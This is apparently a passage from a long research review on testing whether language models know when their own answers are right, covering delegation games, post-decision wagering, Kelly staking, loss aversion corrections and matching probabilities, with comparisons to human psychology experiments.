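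Ackerman's models responded better to the teammate's accuracy, perhaps because they were larger or because they saw a record of 50 questions instead of a single number. No study has varied these two factors separately. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found similarly large differences in how readily models passed on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. Neither size nor architecture predicted these differences, so a tester has to measure each model's bias.

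Despite their biases, all seven models that You and colleagues tested asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the most confident tenth. You and colleagues adjusted for the prices and the expert's accuracy, but the confidence itself may still have come from difficulty cues.

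A further experiment suggests that the bias lowered scores more than any failure to pick the right questions did. You and colleagues replaced the models' choices with a rule that compared the expected scores of answering and asking. The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only the model's overall accuracy, ignoring its confidence on individual questions, did just as well.

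### Is the signal really confidence?

Several weaknesses in the Delegate Game could make the models' self-knowledge look worse than it is. Baseline correctness is a noisy measure of confidence, partly because some guesses are correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right. If it answered exactly the 40 it knew and delegated the rest, its choices would perfectly match what it knew, but their correlation with baseline correctness would be only 0.74. Confident mistakes would lower the correlation further.

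The models' answers also changed between the baseline and the game. Even on questions a model chose to answer in the game, its answer differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models changed theirs more often. Nothing in the game should have changed the answers, so the different prompt must have been enough to do it. If a model got a question wrong in the baseline but would now get it right, answering is the correct decision, yet the analysis counts it as a mistake. Excluding the changed answers reduced the newer models' advantage but didn't eliminate it. Repeated baseline runs would reduce this problem, especially with a prompt similar to the game's.

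Entropy avoids the problem of lucky guesses, but it could correlate highly with delegation even without a separate judgement of confidence. In the multiple-choice game, the "T" for the teammate competes directly with the answer letters, so the response-strength model from the animal research would also produce this correlation.

Ackerman tried to rule out this explanation with a version in which the model only decides whether to answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and then answers. The correlations with entropy were smaller but generally remained for the selected models Ackerman tested. Competition between the letters may therefore explain part of the original result, though the awkward instructions could also have confused the models. The decision-only version is better for drawing conclusions about self-knowledge because it removes a rival explanation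 with few drawbacks.

Ackerman also tested whether including the teammate helped. In a simpler "Pass Game", a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing earned nothing. The results were broadly similar, but the models' choices followed their estimates of how many people would know the answer more closely than in the Delegate Game (a difference of 0.07 in area under the curve). The models' choices in the Delegate Game seemed to follow entropy more closely, by 0.036, but this difference wasn't quite significant. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their ratings usually depended more on difficulty cues, and less on entropy, than their choices in the Delegate Game did. So the teammate reduces the influence of difficulty cues but doesn't remove it.

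The models' explanations don't help much in deciding between these interpretations. When the prompt didn't restrict replies to a letter, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice by citing its earlier score, which the prompt had never given. It put that score at 22% in one reply and delegated, saying the teammate was better, but put it at 64% in another and answered, saying the teammate was worse.

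A model's written reasoning can create another cue. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, interrupted nine open reasoning models just before they chose between answering and calling a tool, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The models called the tool more often after the second sentence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do unaided, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on random questions. A model that delegates after writing that it is unsure may just be following its own words, whether or not they are accurate.

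Ackerman's evidence is also all correlational. To show that a confidence signal causes the choice, researchers have to change the signal inside the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did with activation steering.

### Comparing a model with other models

Ackerman's controls rely on features that people can list or models can estimate. Another way to measure shared difficulty is to see how other models do on the same questions. If other models' results predict a model's accuracy as well as its own signals do, there is little reason to think the model has private information.

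Most such results are discouraging. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict whether their own and each other's answers would be right, and they weren't consistently better at predicting their own. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which kinds of visual task a model should delegate. Using other models' average accuracy scored 0.84, while using the model's own answer probabilities scored at most 0.22, though those probabilities contained some model-specific information.

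Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. Pairs drawn from three models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. When agreement is that common, anything that predicts one model's success will predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its internal activity while it processed the question, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activity. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, it gave a significant advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for maths problems.

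This is evidence that models have some private information about which facts they know, but it doesn't show that they use it. Moran and Whiting's negative results don't settle whether they do, because those results come from yes-or-no reports, which may depend more on difficulty cues than choices do. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reused the Delegate Game with Llama-3.1-8B and found that training the model on decisions to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence, so both may rely on the same signal.

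A tester could combine the two approaches by giving the Delegate Game to two models of similar accuracy and examining the questions that only one of them gets right. If the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of 1,000 questions, about 200 remain, perhaps 100 that only model A gets right and 100 that only model B gets right. Suppose that, of these 200 questions, each model delegates 30 of the 100 it gets right and 50 of the 100 it gets wrong. A cue that makes a question look hard to both models can't explain this, because it would lead them to delegate the same questions.

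Each model could still have learned that it is weak on certain subjects, such as sport or chemistry. The tester can check for this by making the same comparison within each subject. If A still delegates the sports questions that it gets wrong and B gets right, and B does the opposite, neither a general impression of difficulty nor a rule about sport is enough to explain their choices.

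## Asking for a bet after the answer

Post-decision wagering, unlike delegation, gives the tester an answer to every question. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed such bets in 2007 as an objective measure of awareness in people.

In post-decision wagering, a person makes a decision, such as whether a faint pattern was on a screen, and then bets a small or a large sum on it. She wins the sum if she was right and loses it otherwise. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring this to a confidence rating: money motivates people to reveal what they know, and a bet avoids words such as "aware" and "confident", which people interpret differently.

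### The original experiments

One experiment tested GY, a man with blindsight. A car accident had damaged areas of his brain that process vision, and he insisted that he was only guessing about things in his blind field. But he correctly judged whether a faint pattern had appeared there on 70% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that he bet high on only 48% of these correct choices. When he consciously saw a pattern, he bet high much as anyone else would.

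In another experiment, healthy volunteers studied strings of letters and then learned that the strings had followed a hidden rule. They judged whether new strings followed it too, and bet either $2 or $4 on each judgement, according to Scientific American. They were right 81% of the time, but bet high on only 45% of their right judgements and 32% of their wrong ones. At these rates, they would have won about $1.85 per string, compared with $2.48 if they had always bet high. Persaud and colleagues took such missed winnings as evidence that people were using knowledge they weren't aware of.

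The volunteers' bets still contained some information. Under signal detection theory, 45% and 32% give a sensitivity of 0.34 and a cautious criterion of +0.30, so the volunteers lost some of the money just because they were reluctant to bet high. GY's 48% is harder to interpret without knowing how often he bet high after wrong choices. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* adds that changing the size of the bets can change this share, partly because people dislike losses.

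The last experiment used four decks of cards, two of which made money on average and two of which lost it. People came to prefer the winning decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before betting aggressively. This delay disappeared when the experimenters asked people every ten trials what they knew about the decks. But *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* notes that people began to prefer the winning decks at the same point whichever questions they were asked. Testers of language models should expect similar interference, since asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence figure also changed how often it abstained in experiments by Zong and colleagues.

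Critics disputed the claim about awareness. Anil Seth argued that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's results even if his choices and bets relied on the same visual evidence. Persaud replied that GY used the evidence profitably for one decision but not the other, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness.

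A tester can ignore this dispute if the only question is whether a model's bets separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But betting loses its main advantage over ratings when the subject is a language model, because the model doesn't receive money.

### Four ways to take the bet

Suppose a model has answered "Sugeno" to the Rosenblatt question and has a chance p of being right. The tester could let it choose between a high and a low stake, let it choose any stake, ask it to quote odds, or offer a bet that it can accept or refuse.

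At even odds, a stake of s points earns s(2p − 1) points on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. A model that maximizes its expected score will bet high when p is above 0.5 and low when it is below, so its choice shows only whether p is above or below 0.5. On a two-option question, its preferred answer is always at least 50% likely to be correct, so it never has a reason to bet low. Adding stakes between the high and low ones doesn't help. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* describes experiments with four stakes from €5 to €20, but at even odds, someone who maximized expected money would use only the highest and the lowest.

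Uneven payoffs can move the switching point. If the high bet wins W or loses L and the low bet wins w or loses l, the break-even probability is

$$\frac{L-l}{(W-w)+(L-l)}.$$

For example, if a high bet wins 2 points or loses 4, and a low bet wins or loses 1, the two bets have the same expected score when the probability that the answer is correct is 0.75.

A model that can stake any amount up to its whole bankroll still reveals only one bit if it maximizes expected money at even odds. Each extra point it stakes raises its expected winnings when p is above 0.5 and lowers them when p is below, so it stakes everything or nothing. *DualStake* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model in proportion to its stated confidence when it is right and penalizes it by the same amount when it is wrong. The researchers warn that this may push confidence to extremes, so they limit how much a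 model can gain from extreme confidence.

A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth behaves differently. As *KellyBench* (2026) explains, this policy gives the fastest long-run growth over repeated bets. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of its bankroll at even odds, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the quantity to maximize as

$$p\log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

The slope is zero when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly stake, and a tester who knew that a model followed the rule could calculate p as (1 + f)/2.

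| Chance of being right | Stake that maximizes expected money | Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

However, the tester usually doesn't know which policy the model follows. A stake of 20% could mean a 60% chance of being right under the Kelly rule or 70% under the half-Kelly rule. Gamblers commonly bet less than the Kelly stake because they can lose a lot of money if they overestimate their chances. Someone who repeatedly stakes 80% of their bankroll on bets with a 60% chance of winning will typically lose about a quarter of it per bet. Freely chosen stakes can therefore rank a model's answers by confidence, but the tester can't infer the probabilities from them.

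Quoted odds do give a probability, at least in theory. If the model quotes 7:3 that its answer is right, the implied chance is 70%. The tester still needs to give it a reason to be honest. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a payment rule for the people it compared with models. A person states a confidence c, and the experimenter draws a random number X between 0 and 1. If X is below c, she wins a prize if her answer was right. Otherwise she wins it with probability X. Her total chance of winning is

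$$cp + \int_c^1 x\,dx = cp + \frac{1-c^2}{2},$$

which is highest when c = p. But the incentive is weak. If her true chance is 70%, she wins 74.5% of the time by saying so, and 72.5% of the time if she says 50% or 90%.

The tester can also check whether quoted odds are consistent with each other, though consistent odds can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model gives the four names in the Rosenblatt question probabilities that add up to 1.10. Someone could sell it a ticket on each name for 1.10 points in total and owe it only 1 point, whichever name was right. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied this check to 15 models' forecasts about shares. In 100 tests of GPT-OSS-120B, the profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked and was at least 1% in six of them.

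If the tester offers a bet that wins *a* or loses *b*, the model should accept when p is above the break-even probability, *b*/(*a* + *b*). This is the same rule as for answering and abstaining. One offer shows only which side of the break-even probability the model puts p on, but the tester can offer other bets on the same answer in new conversations. If the model accepts a bet with a break-even probability of 0.7 and refuses one at 0.8, it has put its chance of being right between the two.

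A badly designed bet can also lead the model to answer wrongly on purpose, a problem that *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) analyses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the model can then stake 10 points at even odds for or against its answer. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer and betting on it earns an average of 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 points. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and betting against it earns 10 points. The tester can prevent this by allowing only bets that the answer is right, or by not mentioning the bet until the model has answered. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains models to state the true probability that their answers are right, similarly rewards confidence in an answer the model has already given.

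### Bets on chances, forecasts and other models

Early research tested whether models could handle bets at all. *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022) tested four models related to BERT, a small language model from Google. The models had to choose the better outcome in bets on chance events such as coin tosses, not on their own knowledge. They succeeded only after training on bets with the same structure. Changing the structure lowered their performance by more than 25% on average, though it remained well above chance.

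The strongest models now seem much less sensitive to how a decision is described. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their choices under several descriptions of the same decision, including bets. Weaker models changed their choice at different probabilities depending on the description, but the strongest mostly didn't. A model that changes its choice at a different probability when betting isn't necessarily making a mistake, because it could be averse to risk when it bets.

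In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models choose how much to bet, but on other models' answers. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking then read each question, with a short description of each of the six, and predicted which of them would get it right. In one condition they only made predictions. In the other, they started with 1,000,000 coins of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction at even odds. In both conditions, they learned the results after each of four rounds.

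| Stake in coins | Bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). Accuracy rose more across the rounds with betting, by 12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9. Nearly half of that difference arose because the betting models started lower, at 75.3% in the first round compared with 79.4% for the others.

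Todasco concludes that the stakes revealed the models' confidence, but part of the pattern may have another cause. Each model had to divide one bankroll among 150 bets per round. Before the last round, the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million coins, so the models could place larger bets, and their accuracy had also risen. Larger bets could therefore have been right more often even if the models had ignored their confidence within each round. This can't explain the 99%, because accuracy in the last round was only 87%, but it could explain much of the gap between 74% and 89%.

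The stakes may also reflect which model was answering more than they reflect the question. Four of the six models got at least 90% right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Predicting that the four were always right and the other two always wrong would have been correct 86% of the time, which is better than the betting models did overall.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the models bet on their own forecasts of football matches at a bookmaker's prices. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. Under the Kelly criterion, though, the stake depends on how far the bettor disagrees with the price. A bettor who gives a team probability p when the price implies q should stake (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bankroll, or nothing if p is below q. Someone who is 75% sure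 of a team priced at 80% should therefore stake nothing on it, while someone who gives an outsider a 40% chance when the price implies 30% should stake about 14%. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its estimated advantage, so the researchers' description of its behaviour as "Kelly-like" seems generous.

Claude's negative correlation could therefore fit a sensible policy, since it staked more on outsiders that it thought the bookmaker had underrated. But these bets tended to lose. Claude bet against the market 58% of the time and was the only one of the four to lose money overall. Even odds are simpler for a tester who wants to measure confidence, because the stake doesn't also depend on a market price.

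*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models in a prediction market often bet against their own high-confidence predictions. Good calibration on ordinary question sets was not enough to predict whether a model would act in line with its confidence.

### Betting on one's own answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is the study closest to the original method. It tested 20 models on 524 questions in six tasks, five of which were learning invented words, judging factual claims, reasoning about other people, dealing with distractions and comparing numbers. After each answer, the model had to reply KEEP or WITHDRAW, and then BET or NO_BET that the answer was correct.

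Cacioli's main measure is the "withdraw delta", the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores +40 points. The table gives the average over the five tasks for some of the models, along with their accuracy ranks.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|
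| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

Eight models averaged at least +15. Five others, including four versions of Gemini, kept nearly every answer, whether it was right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it had got every question right in four of the tasks. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and withdrawal as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two measures, which indicates little relationship.

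Some of the scores are based on very few errors. Sonnet's delta was +93.0 on the number comparisons, where it got only two of the 88 questions wrong. Without that task, its average would fall from +39.4 to about +26. Each model also answered each question only once. Moving the cutoffs between the groups by 5 points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

In the sixth task, the model chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they judge their answers well afterwards but don't adjust their strategy beforehand. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation, because even a hint that guaranteed a right answer would earn only half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet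 scored 0.91 out of 1, so answering directly was probably the best choice on almost every question.

The bets are less informative than the withdrawals because Cacioli reports them only for six questions about invented words, all designed to mislead. On these, 17 of the 20 models got every question wrong, then kept and bet on every answer. Those models were evidently confident in their mistakes, but six such questions can't show how well the models bet in general.

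The betting question also didn't specify stakes or odds. Without them, a model that is 80% sure can't work out whether to bet, because the break-even probability could be 50% or 90%. Just before betting, the model also had to say whether it would keep its answer, so consistency alone may have led it to bet on answers it had kept.

A tester could fix both problems by dropping the first question and stating the payoffs. For instance, the tester could offer three bets on each of a model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Each bet would add 1 point if the answer was right and subtract 1, 3 or 9 points if it was wrong, giving break-even probabilities of 50%, 75% and 90%. The tester would offer each bet in a separate copy of the conversation in which the model gave its answer, so that earlier bets couldn't influence later ones. At each penalty, the tester would count how many right and wrong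 answers the model bet on, and compare its score with the scores for accepting every bet and for refusing every bet.

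## Correcting bets for loss aversion

A model that refuses a bet at even odds may put its chance of being right below 50%, or it may give losses more weight than gains. People often do the latter, which psychologists call loss aversion. A tester who ignores loss aversion will mistake it for low confidence.

### How loss aversion moves the break-even probability

Suppose a loss counts L times as much as an equal gain. A bet that wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses λ points if it is wrong is then worth

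$$p - L\lambda(1-p)$$

to the bettor, who should accept it when

$$p > \frac{L\lambda}{1+L\lambda}.$$

With L = 1, this is the ordinary break-even probability. With L = 2, every penalty has the effect of one twice as large.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even probability, L = 1 | Break-even probability, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |

Loss aversion affects the choice between a high and a low stake in the same way. Raising the stake from 1 point to 10 at even odds adds 9 points to both the possible gain and the possible loss, so L = 2 moves the switching point from 50% to 67%. In the 100-question example, the model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions, 60% on another 40 and 30% on the last 20. With L = 2, it would bet high on 40 questions instead of 80, even though its confidence in each answer would be the same.

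The share of right answers that receive a high bet, which the original wagering study used to measure awareness, would fall from 91% to 55%. The accuracy of the high bets would rise from 75% to 90%, so the model could appear to judge its answers better. In signal detection terms, most of the change is in the criterion, which goes from −0.78 to +0.54, while sensitivity goes from 1.11 to 1.30. Sensitivity should not change, but it does here because the formula assumes that confidence follows bell curves, and this example has only three confidence levels.

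### Why varying the penalty does not identify loss aversion

A stricter criterion doesn't reveal its own cause. The rule for accepting a bet is easier to analyse in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} > \ln\lambda + \ln L.$$

Now suppose a different model has no loss aversion but is underconfident. It acts on a probability q whose log-odds are always lower than the true log-odds by an amount b. This model accepts the bet when

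$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} > \ln\lambda + b.$$

The two models make identical choices if b equals ln L, which is 0.69 when L = 2. For example, one model might correctly estimate a 90% chance of being right on one group of answers and 60% on another, but weight losses double. The other might estimate 82% and 43% and weight losses normally. At even odds, both accept bets on the first group and refuse them on the second.

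Offering several penalties doesn't separate L from b, because a change in λ moves both switching points equally. Using several penalties can reveal other kinds of misjudgement. For example, if a model's confidence varies too little between its likely and unlikely answers, its switching points will be too far apart. But the tester would still know only the sum of ln L and b, and would need a different kind of bet to separate them.

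### Loss aversion in experiments with people

In 2008, Schurger and Sher objected to the original wagering study that a person may know her answer is probably right and still bet low because she dislikes losing. Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris pointed out in the same year that the payoffs can also make people look unaware. For example, someone who cares only about her average winnings should bet high on every two-option question at even odds. Her bets would then have no sensitivity, even if she knew exactly which answers were guesses.

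In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested the objection on 13 people. Each person briefly saw a string of letters, judged whether it was a word, and placed a low or high bet on that judgement. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. The experimenters paid out on one random trial from each block, so that people would treat every bet as real.

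People recognized words equally well whatever the stakes, but they bet high on fewer of their right answers as the high bet grew. Most of the change was in the criterion. But for the shortest exposures, the sensitivity of the bets also fell, from 0.91 with the £1 bet to 0.50 with the £10 bet. Fleming and Dolan had no firm explanation for this drop, so a tester can't assume that large stakes affect only the willingness to bet.

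Fleming and Dolan estimated an average L of 2.74 (range 1.94 to 4.53). Their model assumes that people make the best possible use of what they saw when judging their chances, so underconfidence would also have raised these estimates. The effect of the stakes is better evidence that something other than confidence influenced the bets, because underconfidence gives no reason to treat £10 differently from £1. A constant L doesn't explain the effect either, since it gives a break-even probability of L/(1 + L) at any stake, so their model lets the weight of a loss grow faster than the weight of a gain as the sums increase.

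Researchers also disagree about the typical size of L in people. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites three meta-analyses with average estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, which would put the break-even probability for an even bet at 66%, 57% and 52%. There is therefore no standard correction, and L also varies from person to person.

Previous results can affect bets too. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, had students predict red or black on 90 spins of a simulated roulette wheel. In one experiment, 39 students bet between 10p and 90p on each prediction. In two others, each with 40 students, participants rated their confidence on a nine-point scale instead. In the betting experiment, each further loss in a losing streak multiplied the odds of an above-average bet by 1.32. At that rate, a student with a 50% chance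 of betting high after one loss would have a 70% chance after four.

Confidence ratings did not change with the length of the streak, even in the experiment where wrong predictions cost money. If the students had bet more because they thought a win was due, their confidence should have risen too. Studer and colleagues conclude that the students were trying to win back their losses. A tester can keep earlier losses from affecting a language model's bets by offering each bet in a new conversation with no running total. The models in Todasco's experiment saw their results after each round, so their later stakes could reflect earlier wins and losses as well as confidence.

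### Payoffs without losses

Removing losses from the scoring, seemingly the simplest remedy, may not remove loss aversion. In the reward scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a right answer might earn 1 point, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. A bettor may think of the sure 0.75 as already its own, so that a wrong answer counts as losing 0.75 and a right one as gaining 0.25. With L = 2, the break-even probability would then be 86%, the same as with a 3-point penalty, instead of 75%. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that people show strong loss aversion when asked to give up a sure payment for a gamble.

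*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) also avoided the sure payment. Volunteers judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden rule, as in the original wagering study. After each judgement, a volunteer shuffled two cards, one of which carried a prize, and picked one. She then bet on either her judgement or her card. She won a sweet if the bet succeeded and lost nothing if it failed.

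Both choices are gambles for the same prize, so her attitude to losses and risk should not matter. Let u be the value of each outcome to her, p the chance that her judgement is right and r the chance that the card wins. She should bet on her judgement when

$$p\,u(\text{sweet}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{nothing}) > r\,u(\text{sweet}) + (1-r)\,u(\text{nothing}),$$

which simplifies to p > r as long as she prefers a sweet to nothing. With two cards, r is 50%.

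Dienes and Seth tested this card method on 30 students and compared it with two others. A second group of 40 students staked one or two sweets on each judgement and won or lost that number. A third group of 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree.

| Method | Low-confidence choices | Accuracy gap between high and low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stake one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
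| Say "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Bet on the judgement or a card | 28% | 17 points |

The students who could lose sweets were much more cautious, and their bets separated right from wrong judgements no better than a verbal report did. To measure attitudes to risk, Dienes and Seth asked how much people would pay for a one-in-ten chance of £10 and of £100. In the staking group, people who offered less tended to make bets with lower sensitivity (a correlation of 0.52 among 30 people). This is another sign that separating sensitivity from the criterion doesn't fully correct for caution.

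In the card group, the correlation between these offers and the accuracy gap was only 0.04. Dienes and Seth claim that their data rule out a correlation above 0.11, but this seems mistaken. With 30 people, the usual 95% interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.32 to 0.39, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The better argument for the method is that its design gives a person nothing to lose.

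When people preferred the card, their own judgements were still right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the card. Loss aversion can't easily explain this, so people seem to have underestimated what they knew. Mealor and Dienes, in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, used an improved version of the task and also found accuracy above chance when people bet on the random process.

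Another way to deal with loss aversion is to encourage high bets. *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* describes a vision experiment in which participants were told they could bet high every time but should avoid always betting low. This produces enough high bets to estimate sensitivity, but the criterion then depends partly on the instruction. The remedy would be risky for language models, since Moon found that one extra line in the prompt could greatly change how often they abstained.

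### Matching probability

A choice between an answer and a 50% lottery shows only whether the subject's confidence is above or below 50%. Dienes and Seth suggest using other sets of cards, such as two winning cards and one losing card, to test for confidence above 67%. If the tester offers enough different lotteries, the subject's choices reveal its matching probability, which is the chance of winning that makes the lottery and a bet on its answer equally attractive to it.

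Suppose a model has answered "Sugeno" to the Rosenblatt question. The tester lets it choose between winning one point if that answer is right and winning one point if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the model bets on its answer when 60 balls are red and on the urn when 70 are red, its matching probability is between 60% and 70%. The tester could also ask the model directly for the number of red balls at which it would switch. The payment rule with a random number X, described earlier for human subjects, gives a person an incentive to report this number honestly.

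By offering nine lotteries from 10% to 90%, each in a separate copy of the conversation, the tester can also check whether the model's choices are consistent. A model that prefers betting on its answer to a 70% lottery, but chooses a 50% lottery over its answer, has no single matching probability. If the tester instead starts in the middle and halves the range after each choice, four offers are enough to find the right interval, but the tester will miss most such reversals.

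Matching probability removes the effect of loss aversion, but other preferences can still affect the result. People often prefer known odds to unknown ones, and some enjoy betting on their own skill. A model might likewise favour the option that mentions its own answer. To check for this, the tester could include questions with a known chance of success, such as guessing which of four face-down cards is the ace. The matching probability for these guesses should be 25%. If it is 40%, the model favours its own answers for some reason other than their chance of being right.

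### Are language models loss averse?

The most detailed recent measurement found little loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine commercial and open models to choose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. The choices involved only gains, only losses or both, with sums from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times, treating each run as a separate participant.

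Estimates of L ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, which would put the break-even probability for an even bet between 47% and 61%. L was at most 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.04 for GPT-5 nano, the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. A model with this preference could abstain too often if abstaining earns a sure reward, even if it is not loss-averse (L = 1).

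Other studies agree only in part. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to accept or reject 50:50 gambles between a gain and a loss. It found L close to 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found values above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. It fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to the models' choices. Some models' choices did not fit the theory at all, so estimates of L for those models mean very little.

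The choice of gambles can also make L impossible to estimate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) explains that when a gamble offers only losses, L multiplies the value of every outcome. L then has the same effect as decisiveness, which is how reliably the model picks the option it values more. A model with L = 2 and a decisiveness of 1 would make the same choices as one with L = 1 and a decisiveness of 2. The tester therefore needs gambles that combine gains with losses.

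The text around the bet may matter even more. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a fictitious experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin-toss lotteries. Some prompts described these people as loss averse, and others said they sought gains. The models then decided whether to accept the same lotteries. In another experiment, the models first read the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses with averages of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models showed more loss aversion when the text described more of it, even though the text called it a bias.

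The prompts in the experiment with abstracts also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of them may have been following instructions. The result still gives testers good reason not to mention loss aversion in the prompt. It also suggests that a model could acquire loss aversion in training by reading about people who have it.

Language models can choose very differently when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choices between a safe option and a risky one, described by either what would be saved or what would be lost. When the models had no additional information to read, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording.

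Loss aversion makes a gamble with a possible loss less attractive, but the loss wording made the models gamble more, so the wording could push bets the other way. If a tester replaces penalties with rewards and the model's choices change, the new wording may be responsible even if L is 1.

### What a lost point can mean

A language model told "you lose 3 points" loses nothing it could have used, but L can still describe its choices. L measures how heavily the model weights the number after "lose" compared with the number after "win", whether or not it has any interest in the points. The model may have picked up this weighting from human writing about money, or from training that penalized wrong answers.

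Even for people, it isn't clear how much real stakes matter. *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients* found no loss aversion in patients or in a comparison group when people bet without real money. The researchers suggest the lack of real money may partly explain this, but note that hypothetical and real payments usually give similar results. Dienes and Seth found that bets of sweets separated right from wrong judgements about as well as bets of money had in the original study.

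People can also value each extra pound less as they become richer, which makes them cautious without any special dislike of losing. Points have no use outside the test, so this reason for caution doesn't obviously apply. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* argues that maximizing the expected amount of some good is especially strong evidence that a model is neutral towards risk, unless there is reason to think each extra unit would be worth more than the last.

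Asking a model how it feels about losing won't show how to correct its bets for loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg also had the models rate how happy or unhappy each sum would make them, one sum at a time. Most rated their feelings about gains as more intense than their feelings about equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. For small sums, Gemini 3 Flash used 76% of the positive half of the scale but only 19% of the negative half. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices, and their ratings generally didn't explain those choices better than the amounts of money did.

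Some models may respond to penalties so weakly that no single value of L describes them. In Zong and colleagues' study, raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 hardly changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained. To produce the same choices at both penalties, L would have to be a hundred times smaller at the higher one. Before correcting for loss aversion, a tester should check that the model responds to losses.

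### Loss aversion or a habit of declining

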